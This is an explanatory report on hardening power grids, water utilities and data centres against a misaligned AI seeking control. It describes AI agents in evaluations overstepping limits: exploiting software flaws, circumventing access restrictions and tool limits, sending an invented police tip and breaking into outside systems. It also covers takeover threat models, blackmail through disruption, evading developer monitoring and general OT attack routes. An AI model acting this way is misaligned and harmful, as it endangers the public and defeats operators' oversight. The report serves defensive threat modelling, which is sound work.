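# Software hardening as a barrier to misaligned AI seizing critical infrastructure

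## What a misaligned AI could want from power grids, factories and data centres

Software hardening is the practice of changing software, or its settings, so that fewer attacks on it can succeed. Electricity companies, water utilities and cloud providers do it to keep out criminals and foreign governments. Some writers on AI safety have proposed also using it to prevent an AI system that turns on its operators from seizing the power grids, industrial plants and data centres that a society depends on. Whether that could work depends on what such a system would need from this equipment and on how commands reach the equipment.

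### Misaligned AI and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Failing at an intended goal is ordinary incompetence, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market but misjudges a share price. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Training can produce unintended goals by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, misalignment does not require consciousness or hostility. Saying that an AI "wants"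 an outcome is shorthand for saying that its actions tend to promote it.

Takeover means an AI gaining lasting power that people cannot reverse, and most misaligned behaviour would fall far short of it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI controlling a power grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but in certain storms it sends electricity only to A. Town B may suffer badly, but the engineers can still replace the controller. The case becomes dangerous if the AI also breaks into other computers to plan A's supply better, or resists the engineers' attempts to remove it.

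Carlsmith expects misaligned behaviour to lead to power-seeking in sufficiently capable systems. Money, computing power, energy and infrastructure help with almost any goal, so a system that plans ahead and understands its own situation will tend to have a use for them. A little experimental evidence supports this. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents learned to grab movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they earned rewards only for hiding or for spotting the other team. The simulated world was very simple, so the result is weak evidence of how far a more capable system would go.

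Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this step, including the mathematical theorems, do not establish a claim strong enough to support the fear of catastrophe. This limited objection seems fair, because power could be useful to a system without the system pursuing enough of it to displace humanity. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts the later step, in which a rogue AI overthrows governments by military force, but takes recent break-ins by AI agents seriously. Those break-ins are a reason to prepare even if Thorstad is right. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

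The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control. The AI must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity. Hardening restricts access and raises the level of capability an attack would require, but it cannot change the AI's propensity.

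### Why infrastructure matters

AI systems run on chips, the chips need electricity, and all of the equipment wears out. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, examined this dependence in a January 2026 essay. Cotra defines a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems and supporting physical industry that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. Those systems would have to maintain and repair power stations and buildings, presumably with robots, just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. Cotra argues that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be destroying themselves too.

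No one knows how long AI will depend on people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is fifty. Lee argues that robots break down and that many jobs only people can do, such as fixing an occasional fault at a particular mine in Chile, are scattered across the world.

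But AI systems could take over before they are self-sufficient. Cotra finds it plausible that they could robustly control the world while people still did key physical tasks. Infrastructure would then matter as leverage, because an AI that could cut off a city's water and electricity could make demands of its residents, including those who keep the power stations running.

Cutting the electricity is also a possible way to shut down a rogue AI, though a poor one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to such a system fast enough. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power. An AI that controlled the grid could remove even this weak safeguard.

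A misaligned AI could also gain control of infrastructure without breaking in, if operators put it in charge. Measures that keep intruders out would not prevent this. Dan Hendrycks, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the savviest AI agents to "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids", which would make people less able to deactivate them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

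### Control and disruption

Control of a system here means the ability to steer it at will and to keep that ability. Disruption is only stopping or damaging it. The 2026 attacks on US water systems were disruption. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they altered water pressure in some towns. Control is much harder to achieve, because the attacker's commands have to work every time and the attacker has to keep control of the system after the owners notice, change the passwords and send crews to the site.

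Owners can also lose control while formally remaining in charge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on advanced AI and infrastructure security, warns that "nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during incidents", because automated systems can act too fast and too opaquely for a person to intervene.

An AI that needs the grid has a reason to avoid even small acts of sabotage, since the damage may spread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial systems. A grid's control network loses one microwave link, and the resulting loss of monitoring forces a large generator off line. A substation then loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

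A misaligned AI's interest in keeping infrastructure running gives people only limited protection. A data centre with its own generators could keep running through a blackout until its fuel ran out, while nearby homes had no power. An AI might also cut power only to regions it didn't run in. And an AI that was about to be shut down would have little to lose by causing a blackout. So a defence that stopped an AI from controlling infrastructure, but not from easily disrupting it, would still let the AI blackmail people by threatening disruption.

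### From the control room to the pump

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that run physical equipment. For example, suppose an operator at a water company wants to keep a hilltop tank fuller overnight. The operator enters a new target level, called a set point, on a screen in the control room. The screen belongs to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from many distant sites and sends commands back to them. Its central server sends the set point to the pumping station by radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite.

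At the station, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off, stores the new number. It compares this number with the reading from the tank's level sensor and switches on the pump motor if the water is too low. It keeps repeating the comparison without further instruction from the control room. The server collects new readings from the station at a fixed interval (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), and the operator watches the level rise on the screen. On a power grid, commands follow the same route to a breaker in a substation, which opens to disconnect a line or closes to reconnect it.

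Because the PLC works locally, the pump can keep running when the radio link fails. For the same reason, anyone who changes the PLC's program changes what the pump does, whatever the control room orders. The operator may not notice, since the pump may be many kilometres away and the screen is the only view of it. NIST's list of possible incidents includes false readings that disguise an unauthorised change or lead operators to take the wrong action.

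Hazardous plants add a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Designers traditionally kept this system physically apart from the ordinary controls. Some newer designs let the two communicate, which is convenient but gives an intruder another possible path of attack.

### How this differs from an office, and what a cloud adds

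Most computer security was developed for office machines, and much of it works poorly in industrial plants. Offices prioritise the confidentiality and integrity of their data, while plants put human safety first and then the process, which often has to run without a break. Offices routinely restart faulty computers, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and its engineers and the vendor may both have to test an update before it is installed. NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years and industrial equipment ten to fifteen or more, so a controller can easily still be in use after its maker has stopped fixing it. Many controllers also lack the memory or processing power for encryption.

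Isolation used to make up for much of this. Older plants ran proprietary protocols on networks with no outside connection. Companies have since given up much of that isolation by moving to standard computers, internet protocols and remote access, because these are cheap and let staff diagnose faults from a distance.

A cloud is a group of data centres whose owner rents out computing over a network. Customers send requests to the cloud control plane, the software and accounts that create, move, configure and stop machines. One powerful account there can command a very large number of machines. This would give a misaligned AI somewhere to run, which a pumping station could not. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that an AI with access to cloud infrastructure could create new computing resources or smuggle out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. One anonymous participant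 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, rated the companies that provide AI infrastructure as extremely vulnerable because more computing power would help an AI increase its own capabilities.

In some of the newer systems that NIST describes, the software that forwards commands to industrial devices may run in a cloud. Whoever controls that cloud account may then be able to reach devices such as pumps.

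### Weaknesses and remedies

A vulnerability is a flaw in design or code that lets an attacker do something that should be forbidden, such as a mistake in a phone's photo viewer that makes it run instructions hidden inside a picture. An exploit is what the attacker uses to take advantage of the flaw, in this case the doctored picture. A misconfiguration is a weakness in how someone has set up a system, rather than an error in its code, such as a home router that still has the factory password. Vulnerabilities and misconfigurations need different remedies, because better code would fix the photo viewer but leave the router open to anyone who knows the factory password.

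The main measures, including preparations for the day when software fails anyway, are these:

- Operators can take industrial controllers off the public internet, where anyone can find them.
- Programmers can rewrite old code in languages that guarantee memory safety, meaning that a program cannot read or write memory it has no right to use.
- For the most critical components, formal verification supplies a machine-checked mathematical proof that the software meets a written specification.
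- Faster discovery and repair of flaws shortens the exposure window, which runs from the time when a flaw can be exploited to the time when the fix is installed.
- Cloud companies can restrict what any one account or program can do through the control plane.
- Where an AI has written the security code, reviewers can check it on the assumption that the AI may be misaligned.
- Segmentation divides a network so that entry to one part does not give access to the others.
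- Grid companies can rehearse islanding, in which part of a grid separates and lives on its own generation, and black start, which is restarting a dead grid without outside power.
- Plant staff can keep up the skill of running equipment by hand, and engineers can fit physical limits that no software command can override.
- Owners can replace, isolate or retire legacy systems, the equipment and software that nobody can practically update any more.

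In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposes hardening as a defence against a hostile superintelligent AI. Once defenders also have AI bug-finders, he expects them to have the advantage in the systems that keep people alive. He acknowledges that many security professionals regard true cybersecurity as a lost cause. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he was replying to, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a leading AI that nobody else's defences can stop.

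## Describing the attacker: skill, speed and points of entry

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree partly because they picture different attackers. A pumping station may keep out a criminal who tries factory passwords but not a military team with a year to prepare, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Security engineers do so in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, abilities and initial access, and defines which outcomes count as a failure of the defence. Testers can then play the attacker it describes.

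A description of the attacker has to cover the whole attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from an American defence contractor, divides an intrusion into seven stages: the attacker studies the target, gets in, establishes a lasting foothold, collects passwords, raises its privileges, moves to other machines and reaches its objective, typically administrative control of the network. An intruder at a water company would then still have to cross into the OT network, work out which PLC runs which pump, send commands that have the intended effect and, for a takeover, keep control afterwards.

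### How a misaligned AI compares with a state hacking team

State hacking teams are the obvious comparison for a misaligned AI, since they already attack industrial equipment. In October 2026 someone changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers in more than 700 French shops, causing fires and ruining food. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Dragos, an industrial security company that tracks 26 threat groups, found that in 2025 attackers moved from waiting inside networks to mapping how plants control their physical processes, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*.

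**Skill.** Lack of knowledge has held human attackers back, as the title of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) suggests. Much industrial equipment is obscure, and Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that only twelve examples of a given system might exist in the world. A human team would seldom spend months studying such a system to attack it once. Wieczorek says an attempt with a language model takes three dollars and three minutes. He probably didn't mean those figures literally, but other experts in the same article agree that AI now supplies knowledge that attackers once needed an engineer to teach them. A threat description should therefore assume that a misaligned AI knows everything in the published manuals, though it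 may still lack the local knowledge that plant staff never wrote down.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in a Booz Allen laboratory got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. At that speed, a night operator who has to phone an engineer before disconnecting a site could easily be too late.

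**Number of copies.** Anyone with enough chips can run a hundred more copies of a model, while no government can quickly train a hundred more specialists in one brand of controller. Human attackers already exploit this. The security company Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that breaks into systems largely by itself, twice as many as a month earlier. A hundred copies are worth less than a hundred independent experts because they share the same blind spots, but they could attack every utility in a region on the same night, when there would be too few repair crews to respond everywhere.

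Harry Thomas, co-founder of the industrial security company Frenos, says in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience," meaning that it needs no food or sleep while it maps a network. Over several years, however, a state may be more patient than an AI. A government can leave an intrusion dormant until a war, while an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has a reason to act soon.

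A misaligned AI differs most from a state team in its access. A state team normally has to get in from outside, while a misaligned AI may already be inside because the company uses it to write code or schedule pumps. The state team's one advantage is that it can send someone to the substation, whereas an AI would have to persuade or pay a person to go.

### Six ways in

An attacker needs only one opening, and perfect code would reliably close only one of the six kinds below.

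| Route | Example at a water company | Would flawless code prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code flaw | A bug in the remote-access server lets a stranger run commands | Yes |
| Stolen credential | An intruder logs in with an engineer's real password | No |
| Misconfiguration | A PLC accepts changes from the internet without a password | No |
| Supplier | An intruder arrives through the maintenance firm's own connection | Only if the firm's code was the weak point |
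| Human helper | A technician connects a device after a convincing phone call | No |
| Legitimate access | The company has already put the AI in charge of the pump schedule | No |

Misconfiguration deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of superhuman hacking. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has attacked PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The group needs no exploit because it uses the vendor's own configuration software, according to Help Net Security. Doc McConnell, formerly of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Alspach that many attacks on OT require nothing "particularly novel", and he expects AI to increase the volume and pace of ordinary ones. Recent US warnings fit that view. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks*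 (2026) reports that CISA has published a guide to defending against these frameworks, which target known flaws and weak configurations. In August, federal agencies also warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

Suppliers are attractive targets because compromising one may give an attacker access to dozens of plants. SANS, a security training organisation, counts engineering firms, system integrators and service providers among the main ways into operational technology (OT), since they often hold trusted access and detailed documentation for many sites. A utility that describes only its own network will miss these points of entry.

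The evidence on human helpers comes from AI developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has assembled case studies of AI agents misbehaving, including agents steering a human coworker and coaching a person to act on their behalf. In its earlier experiments, which used invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, some models took harmful actions. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, which is encouraging, but a utility cannot check whether that progress holds for the next model it buys.

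Legitimate access is the hardest route to describe as an attack. In guidance on putting AI into operational technology, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that an AI's model of a process can become less accurate over time, and that safety procedures can be bypassed. Those are accidents, but a misaligned AI could use the same connection that lets a well-behaved one adjust a pump. The threat description should therefore list every AI system the company uses and what each has permission to change.

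### What tests show

In research published in October 2026, Frenos tested whether ten unnamed AI models could plan attacks on industrial targets. It gave them information about the targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps towards a specific objective. Sabin reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts.

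The remaining scores are puzzling. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier, meaning among the most capable, scored only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, scored 36.2%, while the best American one scored 5.2%. Because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker frontier models lacked the skill or refused to use it. The difference matters for describing the threat because a refusal protects a utility from a person who asks a model for an attack plan, but not from a model pursuing an attack of its own.

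Carrying out an attack is also much harder than planning one, because passwords change, valves stick and operators notice odd readings. Frenos sells security to industrial companies, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its figures could still be too low. Thomas said the researchers used a fairly simple harness (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it), and that a better one could have helped the models.

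Booz Allen's tests suggest that Thomas is right. The company set 18 models to break into a live test network, with and without a stolen credential, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software around a model, then closed the gap, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. In a later round, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control in every attempt, both with and without the credential. The highest Chinese score for carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70, compared with an American high of 86. A threat description that names a model but ignores its harness will therefore probably understate the danger.

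Those scores measure control of a network, whereas Booz Allen tested models on industrial equipment, using eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. The models met every objective. Townsend reports that they navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment within minutes. This is stronger evidence than the Frenos plans, because the models carried the attacks out. But moving equipment in a laboratory is much easier than keeping control of a working plant for weeks against its owners. Booz Allen also has an interest in the results, as a contractor whose report urges the United States to accelerate AI for both attack and defence.

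*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell. The institute's researchers built two simulated networks to attack, a corporate one that requires 32 steps to take over and an industrial control system that requires seven. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power a model could use during the attack, meaning that each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A description of the attacker should therefore include its computing power, because a misaligned AI that had seized part of a data centre might use far more on one target than any tester would.

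Another experiment, involving the controllers themselves, showed that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs used by water utilities (Jones, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, 1 September 2026). The experiment showed Claude assisting people, so it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do unaided.

Keeping the strongest models away from the public gives defenders a little time. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. On that estimate, by about May 2027 anyone could download a model with abilities that only the leading closed models had in October. Industrial controllers stay in use so long that a utility buying one now should not base its threat description on 2026 models.

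### People misusing AI, and AI acting on its own

In January 2026 an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, a Mexican metropolitan area of more than five million people. The break-in was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations, in which the attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Alspach reports that, according to Dragos, which examined the industrial side, Claude helped the attacker investigate the network and identify an industrial gateway and a management platform for SCADA equipment, then researched how to get in. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay from Galois, a company that works on formal verification, calls the episode an attempted intrusion into water infrastructure.

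The most worrying detail, which Claw Times attributes to Dragos, is that Claude picked out industrial systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. Claude was still helping a person commit a crime, which matters for defence because a developer can close a criminal's account and the police may find the criminal. If the AI itself is the attacker, there may be no account to close, and it would try to evade the developer's monitoring.

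There is now some evidence of AI systems crossing boundaries that nobody asked them to cross. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
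- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the actions was sending the police an invented tip. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Anthropic regards four earlier incidents as much more serious. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built hacking exercises for Claude, which ran without the usual safeguards. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models that gained access included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according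 to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

These models were not trying to seize anything. Anthropic found that they never stopped working on the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to halt it, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide what they had done. However, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. OpenAI's agents did cooperate, breaking into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

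The public evidence so far is of AI systems breaking rules to finish a task, not secretly planning to control a power grid. But a search of old transcripts is best at finding misbehaviour that no one tried to hide. Even without concealment, one of the four incidents, from January 2026, went undiscovered by Anthropic until August. A threat description for a takeover has to assume an attacker that conceals its actions, although the AI systems in the known cases did not.

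### A description for one water company

For the company with the hilltop tank, a usable threat description could be as short as this:

- **Goal:** The attacker wants to control the pumps and to keep control for thirty days after the staff notice. Cutting off the town's water for more than a day counts as a separate failure, because it would be enough for blackmail.
- **Starting access:** It has a working login to the office network and the remote account of one maintenance supplier.
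- **Skill:** It knows every published manual and can find software flaws that nobody has reported.
- **Speed and scale:** It can reach the control network within 16 minutes of entering the office network, and it attacks neighbouring utilities at the same time, so they cannot send help.
- **Limits:** It cannot enter the pumping station, but it can deceive or bribe one person who can.

The thirty days and the single bribed employee are judgements, and another company might reasonably choose differently. The company can then give testers that login, that supplier account and the strongest model it can obtain, and see whether they can change the tank's set point and keep it changed. They should work on a replica, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and even a failed attack can interrupt the service. A second test should start from the AI that already schedules the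 pumps, with its actual permissions.

The limits on the attacker's abilities are the part of the description most likely to go out of date. But without them, the company would be assuming an attacker that can do anything, like the AI in Kokotajlo's scenario. Every defence fails against such an attacker, so the company would learn nothing about which one to improve. If it writes the limits down, it will know which defences to retest when a new model exceeds a limit.

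## Taking exposed industrial controllers off the internet

The company with the hilltop tank can start by finding every controller that an outsider can reach, then disconnecting it or putting it behind a barrier that checks who is connecting. This needs no new code and is the cheapest of the hardening tasks. Attackers showed the need for it in 2026, when they tampered with controllers that anyone on the internet could reach in American water and energy systems.

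### Why a controller obeys strangers

Modbus is one of the most widely used protocols, or agreed message formats, for industrial machines. It dates from 1979, when the wire between a control room and a pump usually ran on the company's own property. A Modbus message contains the number of the receiving device, a code for an action such as reading or writing a value, and the data. It has no field for a password or signature, and the controller carries out the action as long as the message is well formed. This was reasonable when only the company's own equipment could send messages, but if a controller is connected to the internet, anyone who can reach it can command it.

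Engineers could rewrite the controller's Modbus software in a memory-safe language and prove that it follows the specification, and it would still start the pump on a stranger's command, because the specification allows commands from any sender. Secure versions of several industrial protocols do check the sender's identity, but the equipment at both ends has to support them, and a fifteen-year-old controller often can't. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* warns that OT devices in general lack authentication strong enough for modern threats, and that attackers quickly find exposed ones with search tools. Until the owner replaces such a controller, the owner has to protect it by restricting who can connect to it.

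### Finding every controller

Taking controllers off the internet starts with an asset inventory, which lists every controller and records its model, software version, location, connections and who can log in to it. An inventory does not stop attacks by itself, but owners need one to avoid overlooking devices that should be disconnected. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, a set of voluntary baseline measures, include an inventory partly to help owners find equipment they did not know they had.

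The company should then check which of its devices can be reached from the internet. Scanning services probe public internet addresses and record which devices respond, and both attackers and defenders can search the results. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Immediate Protections as Iran-Linked Hackers Target Internet-Facing Industrial Controllers* reports that one such service, Censys, found 5,219 exposed devices made by Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer of PLCs. Roughly 3,900 were in the United States, and many were on the mobile networks of Verizon and AT&T.

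Mobile connections also tend to be missing from inventories. A contractor may fit a cellular modem at a pumping station to avoid driving there for every reading, and nobody writes it down. The modem gets its address from the phone company, so a scan of the utility's own addresses will miss it. In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) told even water companies with mature security to check for undocumented modems installed by staff, vendors or system integrators (the firms that assemble control systems for utilities). The reliable way to find them is to visit each station, see what is plugged into the controller and compare the SIM cards with the phone bills.

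### Disconnecting, locking and dividing

If nobody needs to reach a controller remotely, staff can disconnect it from the outside network. If somebody does, CISA recommends a gateway or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that users must log in to before they can reach the controller. Either one hides the controller from mass scanning. The gateway is still reachable from the internet, so a flaw in it or a stolen password lets an intruder through.

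Supplier access is a particular problem because the supplier's engineers need to log in, and the utility does not control how they protect their passwords. In the threat description for the hilltop tank, the attacker already has one supplier's account. The utility could keep that account disabled except during agreed appointments, and require a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, at each login.

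Many controllers can require a password before anyone changes their program, but the owner has to turn the check on. A password stops a stranger who finds the device, unless the installer kept the factory password or used the same one for every customer. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into American controllers made by Unitronics. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) reports that the devices were on the public internet with default passwords. The attackers compromised at least 75 of them.

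Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks changes to the program while it is set to "run", and a remote attacker cannot turn it. Staff have to check the program before they set the switch to "run", because otherwise they may lock in a malicious one. The switch may still allow changes to set points, since those are data and not part of the program.

Segmenting the network limits the damage when an intruder gets in anyway. Firewalls separate the office network from the control room, and the control room from each pumping station, and let through only the traffic that each connection needs. Someone who steals an office worker's password then cannot send commands directly to a pump. But an intruder who gains administrator rights on a firewall can rewrite its rules.

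Where data only needs to leave the plant, a one-way link is even stronger. If managers want to see pump readings in the office, a device in the plant can send them as light down a fibre to a receiver in the office, with no fibre running back. No attacker, however skilled, can use a software flaw or stolen password in the office to send a command across the link. But staff can't use it to operate a pump remotely either, and the protection is lost if they run an ordinary cable around it to install updates.

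### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and five other US bodies, describes an Iranian-affiliated group that had been attacking American PLCs since March. Besides switching equipment off, the group copied controllers' programs, altered them and falsified the readings on operators' screens. At one site it loaded a program that kept the downstream equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. During the campaign, the group also disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators.

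The agencies updated that advisory on 22 July. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The worst publicly described case was in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the attackers shut down the controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant and left the city with only the water in its tower. Braham asked residents to use less water for a few hours. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communication with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but its crews kept them running by hand. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency, but its service continued, according to The Hacker News (2026).

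Minnesota's state technology agency counted a system among the 30 affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the activity disrupted anyone's water service.

On 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, reported similar attacks in at least seven states since 27 July. All involved two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. The attackers changed each controller's network address, so the control room could no longer find it, and set a new password to keep the owner out. In some cases they first had to turn on the password feature, which the owner had not been using. Similar network set-ups provided by outside firms may have let the attackers use one method on many customers.

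CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reports that the systems were in at least 12 states, and quotes the agency as saying that attackers commonly got in through programmable logic controllers (PLCs) "connected directly to a cellular modem".

Accounts of the harm differ. The FBI and EPA list flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and CISA mentions boil-water notices. Yet SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* says there were no confirmed disruptions of the water supply. That may be true if it means taps never ran dry, but it understates what happened.

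It is also unclear who was responsible. *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites several officials who said US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit. Two days later, the newspaper reported that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. The FBI named nobody. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence about Minnesota. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, thought responders should treat the attack "like it's Iran until proven otherwise". *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) goes further and calls the attacks Iranian. Iran seems the most likely culprit, but the method was so simple that many other groups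 could have used it.

Most of the July attacks only disrupted operations. Changing a controller's address cuts off the attacker as well as the utility, so nobody can control it remotely. The program that overrode safe limits while keeping equipment running is closer to what a takeover would need, because the owner might not notice it for weeks.

### Scripts written with AI

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from five US agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned that unnamed attackers were aiming AI-generated scripts at five families of Siemens controllers. Some of the targeted models run safety systems. The attackers used scanning services to look for exposed devices with little or no authentication. Their scripts used a free, publicly available software library to read and change a controller's memory and program, and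 imitated ordinary monitoring tools to avoid suspicion.

The agencies believed the attackers were mainly exploring and testing, in preparation for later disruption. The advisory describes no successful attack on a plant, and the weaknesses it lists are known flaws, weak settings and exposed devices. The agencies say AI dramatically reduced the expertise and time required. The old defences therefore still work, but owners have less time to put them in place.

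The advisory also lists signs of a failed defence that staff should look for: changes to a controller with no matching work order, connections from computers that engineers do not use, and activity outside maintenance hours. A careful attacker can avoid some of these signs. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, which found that CyberAv3ngers ran genuine engineering software on rented servers. The group's traffic looked much like an engineer's normal session.

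### A British generator and the Polish energy sites

A cyberattack also shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026, according to a Sunday Telegraph story that blamed hackers linked to Iran. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes the government's reply that the plant was a small-scale generator and that the wider energy system was never at risk. eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Iran-Linked Cyberattack Shuts UK Power Generator for Four Days* notes that British authorities have not confirmed the link to Iran. How the attackers got in does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell which defence would have worked.

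Poland has published far more about the attacks of 29 December 2025, which hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers during snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that every farm had an internet-facing device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway and accepted logins without a second proof of identity. Many farms had segmented their networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that separated the segments. Behind it, they found controllers with factory passwords and disabled those controllers by loading corrupted software or deleting files.

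The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. Even the loss of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid, according to CERT Polska. At the large heat plant, security software blocked an attempt to wipe the computers. At some of the farms, the computer that displays the controls survived because its password was different from the usual one and the attackers failed to guess it.

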